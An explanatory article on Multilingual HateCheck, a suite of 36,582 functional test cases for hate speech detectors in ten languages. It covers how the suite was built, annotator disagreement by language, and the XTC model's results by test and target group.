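# Multilingual HateCheck: functional tests for hate speech detection in ten languages

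## Why test a hate speech detector with specially written cases?

Multilingual HateCheck (MHC) is a collection of 36,582 short texts for testing hate speech detection software in ten languages: Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Each text has a gold label, hateful or non-hateful, and belongs to a functional test, which is a set of cases that test one specific ability and share the same gold label. Paul Röttger, Haitham Seelawi, Debora Nozza, Zeerak Talat and Bertie Vidgen presented the collection in *Multilingual HateCheck*, a paper at the Sixth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH), held in Seattle and online in July 2022. They did the work at Rewire for Google's Jigsaw team, which commissioned it and builds Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring comments for toxicity.

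Multilingual HateCheck defines hate speech fairly narrowly, as abuse aimed at a protected group or at its members for belonging to it. The protected characteristics are age, disability, gender identity, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Abuse of a profession, however severe, therefore counts as non-hateful. Röttger and colleagues say their list of characteristics broadly reflects Western legal consensus, and cite the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the UK Equality Act of 2010 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

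Other researchers define hate speech differently. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets from a single day and counted attacks on political groups as hate (for example, "Greens are vermin"). In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) compared 20 definitions and advise against using protected groups as the defining feature, because the list of groups varies with culture and law, which makes one definition depend on another. A fixed list is still practical for a test suite, though, because it determines most labels in advance.

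### How a detector normally gets its score

Researchers who build a detector collect posts, have people label them, and randomly split them into three parts. They train the model on the largest part, often 80% of the posts, and use a smaller part to choose settings. They hold out the rest as a test set, which they use only at the end to compare the model's predictions with the human labels.

Suppose a held-out test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. A detector flags 120 posts and is right about 60 of them. It has missed 40 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 60 harmless ones. The usual measures then come out as follows:

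- Accuracy is the share of all posts that the detector labels correctly: (60 + 840) / 1,000, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: 60 / 120, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags: 60 / 100, or 60%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. Here it is 0.545.
- Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the hateful and the non-hateful class. The same sum for the non-hateful class gives 0.944, so macro F1 is 0.745, which many papers would write as 74.5.

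A program that labelled every post non-hateful would also reach 90% accuracy on these posts, but its F1 for the hateful class would be zero and its macro F1 only 0.474. Researchers tend to prefer macro F1 for an overall score because hateful posts are a small minority in many collections. Within a single functional test, every case has the same label, so accuracy is enough.

### What a held-out score leaves out

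Macro F1 corrects for the imbalance between the classes, but the test posts still come from the same collection as the training posts and share its peculiarities.

Those peculiarities can be large. Hate is rare (Tonneau and colleagues found it in 0.7% of tweets on average), so dataset builders usually search for it, for instance with keywords, rather than sampling at random. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how this affected a popular dataset of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Many of the tweets discussed whether women should commentate on football, often in sexist terms, and "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive,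 but when the researchers read the same tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive.

Testing on other tweets from the same dataset would not have exposed the problem, because the football rule works on them. The classifier's F1 was 80.5 within the dataset and between 53.0 and 61.7 on five others. A model could also do well by learning one person's style, because a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets.

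The shortcut does more harm when the word is a group name. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Their model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity and gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. They added 4,620 harmless passages to the training data to correct the imbalance, then compared the model before and after by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. AUC barely changed on the held-out test set, from 0.960 to 0.959, but rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on 77,000 artificial sentences made by putting different group names into the same phrases. The held-out test set alone would not have revealed this modest improvement.

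Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) found a similar result in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*. When they removed harmless examples on topics specific to Wikipedia from a training set, the resulting classifiers did better on other datasets and no worse on the original one.

Labels can go wrong in the same way. If annotators regularly mistake some harmless usage for hate, the training and test labels both contain the mistake, and a model that repeats it is scored as correct.

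Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) trained two conventional classifiers on one dataset at a time and found that they lost up to 54 points on datasets they had not trained on. Tonneau and colleagues ran a range of public detectors on existing academic datasets and on their random day of tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs, was 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on the tweets. Part of that drop reflects how rare hate is in ordinary tweets, since a detector that ranked posts at random would score roughly the share of hate in the data. Even so, the best detector did not get precision and recall above 50% at the same time in any of the eight languages and four countries.

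A single average also hides which kinds of text a detector gets wrong, even if the test set is perfectly representative. Suppose that ten of the 900 harmless posts in the example above are counter speech, replies that quote or refer to hate speech in order to oppose it, and that the detector flags all ten. Getting all ten right would raise its accuracy only from 90% to 91%, so nobody could tell from the original score that the detector was flagging all the counter speech.

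### From software testing to HateCheck

Software engineers have long tested programs one required behaviour at a time. In functional or black-box testing, the tester supplies an input and checks the output against what the program should do, without needing to know how the program produced it. The standard reference in this literature is Boris Beizer's 1995 book *Black-Box Testing*. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought this kind of testing to language processing in *Beyond Accuracy*, with a method and software tool called CheckList.

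CheckList users fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and whose columns are kinds of test. The simplest kind is a set of short sentences with known answers. Another changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A third adds something with a predictable effect. For instance, adding an insult to a review should not make the model rate the review as more favourable. Users can turn one idea into hundreds of cases with templates, which are sentences with slots for interchangeable words.

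The tests found failures that were not apparent from benchmark scores. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained a version of the language model BERT to recognise positive and negative film reviews. It was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The method also seems to help people who are new to a task. In a two-hour trial with 18 participants, those who had CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found an average of 6.2 serious bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither.

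Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues applied the idea to hate speech in English in *HateCheck* (2020, formally published in 2021). They put more work than the CheckList team into choosing what to test. Besides reviewing earlier research, they interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations that work on online hate. Most of the interviewees had no technical background, but they had extensive experience of moderation systems, and most had been targets of online hate. When asked what such systems get wrong, they most often said that the systems remove counter speech, in which people quote a hateful remark to criticise it.

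The team drew 59 candidate abilities from the interviews and the literature, then cut them to 29 using two criteria. Each test had to work with a single English text, without images or surrounding conversation. It also had to have a clear right answer, which ruled out humour because whether a joke is hateful depends too much on the values of the person judging it.

Of the 29 functional tests, 18 contain different kinds of hate, including threats, dehumanising descriptions, hate phrased as a question and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 contain contrastive non-hate, which is text that shares words or phrasing with hate speech but is clearly not hateful. Each of these non-hateful cases is a hateful one changed as little as possible. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A detector that reacts only to the group name will get one of the two wrong.

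Templates produced 3,495 of the original 3,901 cases, and the authors wrote the other 406 individually. The templates put the names of seven groups into the same sentences: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators then labelled every case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The authors dropped these and all other cases from the same templates, a total of 173, so that no group would have fewer cases than another. That left 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

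### What HateCheck found in 2021

The suite was tested on two BERT models and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. One BERT model was trained on 24,783 tweets labelled by Davidson and colleagues, and the other on 99,996 tweets from Founta and colleagues. On held-out tweets, the two models had macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3 and accuracy of 91.5% and 92.9%. Only 5.8% and 5.0% of the tweets were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have had higher accuracy, about 94% and 95%.

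The two models labelled 63.2% and 60.2% of HateCheck cases correctly, while a program that called every case hateful would have scored 68.8%. To show where the models failed, the table lists some of the accuracies that Röttger and colleagues reported for individual functional tests, in per cent.

| Functional test | Example | Gold label | BERT (Davidson data) | BERT (Founta data) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
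|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion about a group | "I hate [IDENTITY]." | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate | "We shouldn't let [IDENTITY] suffer." | non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral statement with a group name | "I live with two [IDENTITY]." | non-hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statement with a group name | "[IDENTITY] are great." | non-hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
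| Counter speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." | non-hateful | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Abuse of objects | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | non-hateful | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 100.0 |

Both BERT models did worst on non-hateful sentences containing negated hate, getting only 17 and 16 of the 133 right. Perspective, the best of the four models overall, got five right. SiftNinja scored high on these sentences because it labelled nearly everything non-hateful, and it caught only 9% of the hateful cases. Results on the hateful and contrastive tests therefore have to be read together.

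Because the templates differ only in the group name, the suite could also show whether a detector protected some groups less than others. The model trained on the Davidson data correctly classified 34.9% of the template cases that named women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups.

These results are for models available at the time. In October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues reported macro F1 scores of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.974 for GPT-5.6 Luna, two large commercial models, on the same English cases. Jev, a hosted model built to choose among fixed answers, scored 0.960 at about 97% lower inference cost than the best large model. The smaller models that the team ran on its own hardware without further training scored between 0.41 and 0.94.

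The HateCheck paper warns that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness, and that the suite should complement held-out evaluation, not replace it. The HateDay results support this warning. The detectors that averaged 9.4% on random tweets averaged 87.2% on HateCheck and its multilingual successor. About 70% of the cases in those two suites are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 70%.

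HateCheck was also limited to English. Kirk and colleagues soon produced a similar suite for hate expressed with emoji, and Manerba and Tonelli produced a smaller one for abuse detectors in general, but these were in English too, as were most labelled datasets. Someone moderating posts in Hindi or Polish could at best check a detector's score on held-out data, and had no ready-made way to find out whether it confused counter speech with hate. Röttger and colleagues argue that this lack of good evaluation held back detectors for other languages and left billions of people with less protection. They write that MHC was the first diagnostic dataset for hate speech detectors in any language other than English.

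## How was the suite built for ten languages?

Rewire built the new suites on commission from Google's Jigsaw team. Röttger and Vidgen started and ran the company together, as Röttger (2023) recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*. By the time of the thesis, Jigsaw was using HateCheck in developing its own models.

Rewire's team included one native-speaking expert for each of the ten languages. All ten had worked on hate speech before, as researchers or annotators. They started from the English cases and wrote the new ones between November 2021 and January 2022.

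### From an English template to a published case

One of the simplest English templates, "I hate [IDENTITY]", belongs to the test for strong negative emotion about a group. The test makes sense in any language, so the team kept it for all ten.

The Italian expert needed two versions of the template, "Odio i [male_IDENT_P]" for masculine plural nouns and "Odio le [female_IDENT_P]" for feminine ones. Even then, the article sometimes changes with the noun, as in "Odio i gay" but "Odio gli immigrati".

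After the group names were inserted, three native speakers labelled each sentence. The first entry in the published Italian data, *hatecheck italian*, is "Odio i trans". Its gold label and all three annotator labels are "hateful". The entry also gives the functional test, the target group and the template. Two more columns flag any disagreement between the gold label and the annotators' majority, one for the case and one for its template.

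Other languages posed different grammatical problems. In *hatecheck polish*, the same template has a single slot, but the group name changes its ending when it is the object of the verb, so "geje" (gay people) becomes "gejów". German noun phrases vary with gender, number and grammatical case, which marks a noun's role in the sentence. Röttger and colleagues give the example of "der Jude" (the Jew), which becomes "den Juden" when it is the object. A feminine phrase such as "die Frau" (the woman) has the same form as subject and object. With only one kind of slot, many German test cases would have been ungrammatical, and a detector might have misclassified them because of their grammar rather than their content. Mandarin nouns do not change in this way, so one kind of slot was enough.

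The team encouraged the experts to adapt cases freely rather than translate them word for word, because a literal translation can lose what a case is meant to test. "Murder that beat" is English slang for performing brilliantly to a piece of music, but in most languages a literal translation would be a confusing remark about killing. Slurs are even harder to translate, because the literal equivalent of an English slur may be an ordinary word in another language, which would leave a harmless sentence with the gold label "hateful".

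Swear words vary just as much. In the test for profanity without hate, one Egyptian Arabic case means roughly "I have to try as hard as I can not to be a donkey". "Donkey" is an insult in Egypt, but an English translation of the sentence would contain no profanity, so it would not test for profanity. Some cases have no suitable translation, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a later collection for Southeast Asian languages, omits some templates for this reason.

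### How 29 tests became 34

All ten languages share 22 functional tests, 13 with hateful cases and nine with non-hateful ones.

| Class | Tests with hateful cases | Tests with non-hateful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | strong negative emotion; very negative description; dehumanisation; implicit derogation | |
| Threats | direct threat; threat phrased as what ought to happen | |
| Slurs | hate using a slur | |
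| Profanity | hate using a swear word | swearing without hate |
| Pronouns | hate completed by a pronoun in a later clause; the same in a later sentence | |
| Negation | negated positive statement | negated hateful statement |
| Phrasing | hate as a question; hate as an opinion | |
| Group names | | neutral statement; positive statement |
| Counter speech | | reply that quotes hate; reply that refers to it |
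| Other targets | | abuse of objects; abuse of individuals; abuse of groups that are not protected |

The remaining tests, which vary by script, contain hateful sentences with altered spelling, which people sometimes use to get past filters. The eight suites in Latin script have five such tests: swapped letters, missing letters, words run together, extra spaces inside words, and leet speak, in which digits replace letters (the Hindi word "itni" becomes "1tni").

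The Arabic suite keeps only one of those five, the extra spaces, and adds four of its own: Latin characters used as replacements, repeated letters, accepted alternative spellings, and Arabizi. Arabizi is an informal way of typing Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for some of the sounds that Latin letters do not cover. For example, one case writes the word for "the kinds" as "alanwa3", where the 3 stands for the letter ʿayn, which looks like a mirrored 3.

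Mandarin has none of the five but has three others. The first replaces a character with another that has the same pronunciation, such as 沙 ("sand") for 杀 ("kill"), both pronounced *shā*. The second splits a character into its parts, so that 狗 ("dog") becomes 犭句. The third replaces a character with its spelling in Pinyin, the standard system for writing Mandarin in Latin letters.

The suite therefore has 22 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 34 different tests, though no language has all of them. Arabic has 22 + 1 + 4 = 27, the eight Latin-script suites each have 22 + 5 = 27, and Mandarin has 22 + 3 = 25.

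The team dropped two of HateCheck's tests because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples. One covered slur homonyms, words that look like a slur but have an unrelated meaning. The other covered reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves. Reclaimed slurs had been one of the most revealing tests in English. Röttger and colleagues reported in 2021 that none of the four detectors got more than 39.5% of those cases right. Some of the ten languages may well have reclaimed slurs of their own, and for those languages MHC cannot show whether a detector penalises people for the way they describe themselves.

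### Languages, groups and numbers

Each suite uses one widely spoken variety of its language. The Arabic is Egyptian, the Portuguese Brazilian and the Spanish Argentinian, while the Dutch and French are European. The German is High German, and the Italian, Polish, Hindi and Mandarin are the standard varieties. Arabic and Mandarin appear in their usual scripts, except in the spelling tests. The Hindi suite uses Latin letters, as many people do online, instead of the standard Devanagari script. A good result on it therefore does not guarantee that a detector can handle Devanagari.

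Every suite covers seven protected groups, with the same number of template cases for each. The team varied the groups to suit each culture. Women, trans people and gay people appear in all ten languages. The Hindi suite also includes lower-caste people and people from North-East India, the Portuguese and Spanish suites include indigenous people, and the Polish one includes Asian people. Users can add other groups to the templates.

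Although the target groups were chosen locally, all ten suites use the same definition of hate speech, with a list of protected characteristics that reflects Western law. Röttger acknowledges in the thesis that other legal systems define hate speech differently. The United Arab Emirates, for example, does not treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic, but does outlaw insults to God, prophets, holy books and places of worship. Someone enforcing such rules would need different gold labels for some cases, and additional tests.

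Of the 36,582 cases, 25,511 (69.7%) are hateful and 11,071 are not. Overall, 88.6% of the cases were generated from templates, and the experts wrote the rest, around 4,200, individually. The cases average 8.5 words. Polish has the most cases, with 3,815, and Mandarin the fewest, with 3,378, because the suites differ in their number of tests and slurs. This make-up is close to that of the English suite.

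### How far can the labels be trusted?

The experts determined the gold labels, and the team then recruited more than 120 native speakers, at least 12 per language, to check them. Appen, a company that supplies crowdworkers, provided the recruits and guaranteed that they were native speakers, but gave no other information about them. For the English suite, the team had hired ten people who had all labelled hate speech before, tested them on 100 practice cases and given them individual feedback.

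The annotation was prescriptive, meaning that annotators had to apply written guidelines and set aside their own views of what is hateful. The term comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, contrasts it with descriptive annotation, which aims to record what different people think. To illustrate the difference, they had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets. Average agreement between annotators was 73.9% in the group that gave personal opinions, 93.7% in the group that followed detailed guidelines, and 72.5% in a control group that had only a short definition of hate speech. The definition alone made no visible difference, so agreement depends a lot on whether annotators read and apply the full guidelines.

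The results for MHC varied widely by language. The table shows how often at least two of the three annotators disagreed with the gold label.

| Language | Cases | Share of the suite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 789 | 21.22 |
| Mandarin | 388 | 11.48 |
| Dutch | 362 | 9.61 |
| Arabic | 252 | 7.05 |
| Hindi | 174 | 4.88 |
| German | 153 | 4.20 |
| Portuguese | 152 | 4.12 |
| Spanish | 90 | 2.40 |
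| Polish | 78 | 2.04 |
| Italian | 27 | 0.73 |

Together, these are 2,465 cases, or 6.7% of the collection, and almost a third of them are French. A detector that matched the majority of the French annotators on every case would get only 78.8% of the French suite right, while one that matched the majority of the Italian annotators would get 99.3% of the Italian suite right.

Only 0.6% of cases in HateCheck were in dispute. The real gap is wider than the difference between these percentages, because HateCheck's four-out-of-five standard was stricter and MHC's figures leave out cases where only one of three annotators dissented. For example, two annotators labelled the Mandarin version of "Seeing gay people in this place makes me so angry" as hateful and one did not, so the published data do not flag the case.

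HateCheck removed the disputed cases and all others from the same templates. Multilingual HateCheck removed no cases. Its language experts had reviewed the disagreements and attributed the vast majority to annotators who had not followed the guidelines. These annotators had labelled obvious slurs as non-hateful, confused hate with general abuse, or marked abuse of unprotected targets as hateful. One German case of the last kind means "I really can't stand politicians like you". Many people might call that hateful in everyday speech, but politicians are not a protected group.

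There are good reasons for keeping the cases. If a written definition determines the right answer, a vote against that answer does not make it wrong. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, likewise considers a single gold label appropriate for prescriptive annotation, and warns that discarding disputed cases can remove the difficult ones. In French, the old rule would have removed at least 789 cases, a fifth of the suite, and probably many more. The losses would have differed greatly between languages.

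The explanation is less certain. In 21.22% of the French cases, two or three labels contradict the gold label, so at least 14% of all individual French labels must be contradictory. If the annotators made mistakes independently and at a constant rate, that rate would have to be about 30%, compared with 5% in Italian. This is a high rate of careless mistakes for native speakers with clear instructions. Abuse of unprotected targets can't explain most of the disagreements either. The English suite has 192 such cases, and if the French suite has about as many, they could make up only a quarter of the French disagreements even if the annotators got every one wrong.

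In their 2021 paper on annotation, Röttger and colleagues write that disagreement in prescriptive annotation can mean either that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Inadequate guidelines could not easily explain why the rate of disagreement was 29 times as high in French as in Italian, assuming that annotators in all ten languages had equivalent instructions. But the French cases might be less clear than the Italian ones. The reviewers were poorly placed to notice this because each language had only one expert, who presumably both wrote the cases and judged the disagreements.

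Better records would have helped to settle the matter. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally do not note which guideline they relied on for each label, and proposes that they do. Without such notes, it is hard to tell a misread rule from a missing one. Another option is to use hidden checks, as in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in several Arabic dialects. Annotators unknowingly labelled some comments with clear answers and some that they had already seen. They got 98.3% of the clear ones right on average and repeated their own earlier label 93.4% of the time, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of their disagreements. Röttger and colleagues describe no such checks for MHC.

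Other teams handled annotator disagreements differently. The two annotators of *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a Hindi suite, discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus, while *SGHateCheck* (2024), for languages of Singapore, leaves out cases whose annotations did not match the intended label. The advantage of MHC's approach is that anyone can compute a detector's score with and without the disputed cases and templates, since the team flagged them and published every annotator's label. This will rarely matter much for Italian, Polish or Spanish, but a French or Mandarin score is hard to interpret without both numbers.

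### Limits on comparing languages

Röttger and colleagues caution that comparisons between languages are not strictly like-for-like, because the cases are not literal translations of one another. The experts had freedom to write realistic cases, so one may have written harder sentences than another. Arabic and Mandarin also have separate spelling tests. Even groups with the same English label can differ. The team compares results for French, Italian and Mandarin under the heading "immigrants", although the French cases name refugees and the Mandarin cases name foreigners. These differences do not affect a comparison of two detectors on the same suite, since both are tested on identical sentences.

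The selection of tests is based on the interviews for HateCheck, which took place in a setting that Röttger and colleagues call Anglo-centric. They held no new interviews for the other languages. The experts could reword cases and the spelling tests could be adapted to the script, but a form of hate that is common in Hindi or Arabic and unknown in English would have no test of its own. Röttger and colleagues suggest further interviews to find such gaps.

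## What did the suite reveal about a multilingual model?

To try out the new suites, Röttger and colleagues trained a detector called XTC and tested it in all ten languages. They built it on XLM-T, a language model that Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados introduced in *XLM-T* (2021). Barbieri and colleagues started with XLM-R, a model trained to predict hidden words in web text in 100 languages, and continued that training on 198 million tweets. English, Portuguese and Spanish were among the most common languages in the tweets. Because one model handles all the languages, what it learns from labelled examples in one language can carry over to others.

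Röttger and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, which means that they continued its training on labelled examples. They combined three collections of tweets.

| Language | Tweets | Hateful (%) | Targets of hate covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4,950 or 6,600 (the paper gives both figures) | 41.5 | immigrants, women |
| Italian | 8,100 | 41.8 | immigrants, Muslims, Roma |
| Portuguese | 5,670 | 31.5 | many groups |

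XTC's results in these three languages are many-shot because it was trained on a full labelled dataset for each. Its results in the other seven are zero-shot because it was not trained on any labelled hate speech data in those languages.

The datasets differ in more than language. Basile, Bosco and colleagues prepared the Spanish tweets for a contest, which they describe in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019). Only about 10% of the tweets they first annotated were hateful, so they raised the share. The Portuguese data has a much broader scheme, with 81 categories of hate speech, as Fortuna explains in *A Hierarchically-Labeled Portuguese Hate Speech Dataset* (2019). Agreement among its annotators on which tweets were hateful was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

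### Held-out scores and MHC scores

XTC's macro F1 was lower on MHC than on the held-out test sets in all three languages.

| Language | Held-out test set | MHC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.7 | 69.5 | −15.2 |
| Italian | 76.3 | 69.6 | −6.7 |
| Portuguese | 73.3 | 68.5 | −4.8 |

The last column does not by itself show how much the held-out scores overstated XTC's quality, because the two kinds of test contain different material. MHC's non-hateful cases are designed to catch out simple detectors, while many harmless tweets are easy to recognise. MHC also covers groups that the Spanish and Italian datasets leave out, such as disabled people. A detector could therefore do worse on MHC and still perform about as well on ordinary tweets as it did on the held-out data.

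The share of hateful texts differs too, and this affects macro F1 even if a detector's error rates stay the same. Röttger and colleagues do not adjust for it, but their figures allow a rough calculation. In 1,000 Portuguese cases with MHC's overall mix, 697 would be hateful and 303 non-hateful. To get the reported F1 scores of 83.5 and 53.4 for the two classes, XTC must have correctly labeled about 616 of the hateful cases and about 140 of the others. With the same error rates but only 31.5% hateful cases, as in the Portuguese tweets, macro F1 would have been about 59 instead of 68.5, which is about 14 points below the held-out score. The same adjustment lowers the Italian score to about 68 and leaves the Spanish one at about 69. The class balance therefore doesn't explain the drop from the held-out scores, and in Portuguese it offsets most of that drop.

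The held-out scores also depend on the choice of test posts. Röttger and colleagues write that XTC's scores are better than those in the papers that introduced the datasets. However, *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020* (Sanguinetti, Comandini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best Italian contest entry scored 80.9 on tweets, although the test tweets may not have been exactly the same. ODESIA's results page, *Hate speech detection*, lists only 73.0 for the best Spanish contest entries. They probably faced a harder test than XTC did, because most of the contest's training tweets about women came from an earlier collection, whereas Röttger and colleagues split one pool of tweets at random.

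### How much does a high score for hate mean?

The F1 scores for the hateful class look respectable in every language, at between 76.1 and 83.5.

| Language | Setting | F1, hateful | F1, non-hateful | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | zero-shot | 81.8 | 61.1 | 71.5 |
| Italian | many-shot | 81.5 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Spanish | many-shot | 79.9 | 59.1 | 69.5 |
| German | zero-shot | 82.6 | 55.2 | 68.9 |
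| Portuguese | many-shot | 83.5 | 53.4 | 68.5 |
| French | zero-shot | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.6 |
| Dutch | zero-shot | 80.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Polish | zero-shot | 76.1 | 56.4 | 66.2 |
| Arabic | zero-shot | 79.1 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| Hindi | zero-shot | 78.5 | 37.7 | 58.1 |

For comparison, a program that labels every case hateful would have a macro F1 of 41.1, a baseline the paper does not include. Since 69.7% of all cases are hateful, its precision for that class would be 69.7% and its recall 100%, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.697 × 1 / (0.697 + 1), or about 82.2. Its F1 for the non-hateful class would be 0, because it never uses that label.

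XTC's F1 on hateful cases exceeds 82.2 only in French, German and Portuguese, and by less than two points. Its macro F1 is far above 41.1 in every language, so the model isn't useless. But F1 on hateful cases is a very weak measure of its quality, and F1 on non-hateful cases is more informative. Tossing a coin for each case would give a non-hateful F1 of about 38, roughly XTC's score in Hindi.

### Sensitivity to key phrases

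The functional tests show which kinds of non-hateful cases XTC misclassifies. For selected tests, this table gives XTC's lowest and highest accuracy across the ten languages, in per cent.

| Functional test | Gold label | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hateful statement | non-hateful | 10.0 (Hindi) | 43.6 (Mandarin) |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 10.3 (Arabic) | 61.4 (Polish) |
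| Counter speech that refers to hate | non-hateful | 9.6 (Arabic) | 64.6 (Spanish) |
| Neutral statement with a group name | non-hateful | 44.3 (Arabic) | 88.6 (Polish) |
| Positive statement with a group name | non-hateful | 40.0 (Hindi) | 81.4 (Italian) |
| Abuse of objects | non-hateful | 49.2 (Hindi) | 87.7 (Polish) |
| Swearing without hate | non-hateful | 57.0 (Hindi) | 99.0 (Spanish) |
| Direct threat | hateful | 76.4 (Polish) | 97.9 (Mandarin) |
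| Hate using a slur | hateful | 43.3 (Spanish) | 77.1 (Portuguese) |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that XTC is too sensitive to key words and phrases. One of their examples is the French for "I don't hate black people", in which a negation turns a hateful statement into a harmless one. XTC misclassified at least 56% of such sentences in every language. In Arabic, it also flagged about nine in ten pieces of counter speech, such as a question meaning roughly "What made you say that women disgust you?" A platform that removed every post XTC flagged would often have silenced people who were objecting to hate.

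The pattern across tests suggests that XTC reacts to a group name and a hostile phrase in the same text and pays too little attention to how the sentence connects them. Negated hate and counter speech usually contain both. In each of the ten languages, XTC did worse on all three tests of such text than on neutral or positive statements, which have a group name but no hostile phrase, or on abuse of objects, which has a hostile phrase but no group name.

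XTC did more than match words, though. It usually told hateful swearing from harmless swearing, with accuracy above 50% on both tests in all ten languages. It also correctly classified most of the Polish counter speech that quotes hate and most of the Spanish counter speech that refers to it. Röttger and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that XTC misclassified counter speech at very high rates in every language.

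Among the hateful cases, XTC did worst on slurs. It missed more than half of the Spanish ones, despite having Spanish training data, and nearly half of the Polish and Italian ones. Slurs differ from language to language, so a model can't easily infer them from examples in another language. The Spanish data may have contributed too, since its tweets were about women and immigrants and would contain few slurs for other groups.

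Altered spelling had mixed effects. XTC caught 95.2% of French hate in leet speak, but only 60.9% of hate in Arabizi and 58.0% of Polish hate with extra spaces inside words.

### Uneven protection of groups

Röttger and colleagues also used the template cases to check whether XTC performed equally well across the groups. They report macro F1 by group for three languages.

| Target group | French | Mandarin | Italian |
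|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.9 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| Immigrants | 66.8 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Muslims | 66.2 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| Trans people | 65.4 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| Black people | 61.5 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| Disabled people | 61.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Gay people | 56.4 | 70.3 | 68.2 |

The largest gap between groups is in French, where the score for gay people is 14.5 points below that for women. In Italian and Mandarin, the largest gaps are about eight points. Each group has roughly 400 cases per language, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the French gap is too large for that. The French labels are less certain than the others, since the annotators' majority vote contradicted a fifth of them. That would explain the gap only if the doubtful labels were concentrated in sentences about particular groups.

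Röttger and colleagues describe this result as a difference in how accurately XTC classified hate against each group. Macro F1 cannot establish that, because it also counts errors on non-hateful sentences. The low French score for gay people could mean that XTC missed attacks on them, which would leave them exposed to abuse, that it flagged harmless sentences about them, which would suppress ordinary conversation, or both. The two problems would need different remedies. Since the published cases have group labels, anyone who runs XTC on them can count each kind of error separately.

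The training data may explain why XTC scores higher on some groups than others, though the paper does not discuss this. In both French and Italian, XTC scores highest on women, immigrants and Muslims, the groups that the Spanish and Italian datasets concentrate on. In Mandarin, women and immigrants again come first, but Muslims come sixth. XTC may have learned more about the groups that appeared most often in its labelled examples and carried that imbalance into languages for which it had no examples. Three languages are too few to confirm this.

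### Does transfer work better between related languages?

XTC also made different kinds of mistakes in different languages. Röttger and colleagues observe that it flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Spanish and Polish. A calculation like the one for Portuguese above gives a sense of the scale. XTC wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the non-hateful cases in Hindi and Arabic, compared with about a third in Spanish and Polish. It missed about 30% of the hateful cases in Polish and 15% in Hindi and Arabic. Polish hate was especially hard to detect when a pronoun in a later clause completed it, with 65.0% correct, compared with 94.0% in French. (The paper's text gives 94.0% as the Spanish result, which was really 84.1%.)

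XTC over-flagged even in Portuguese, a language for which it had labelled data. It flagged about 78% of the Portuguese cases as hateful, almost as high a share as in Hindi and Arabic, although only about 70% are hateful. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a multilingual model may need to be adjusted separately for each language, including those for which it had no labelled data.

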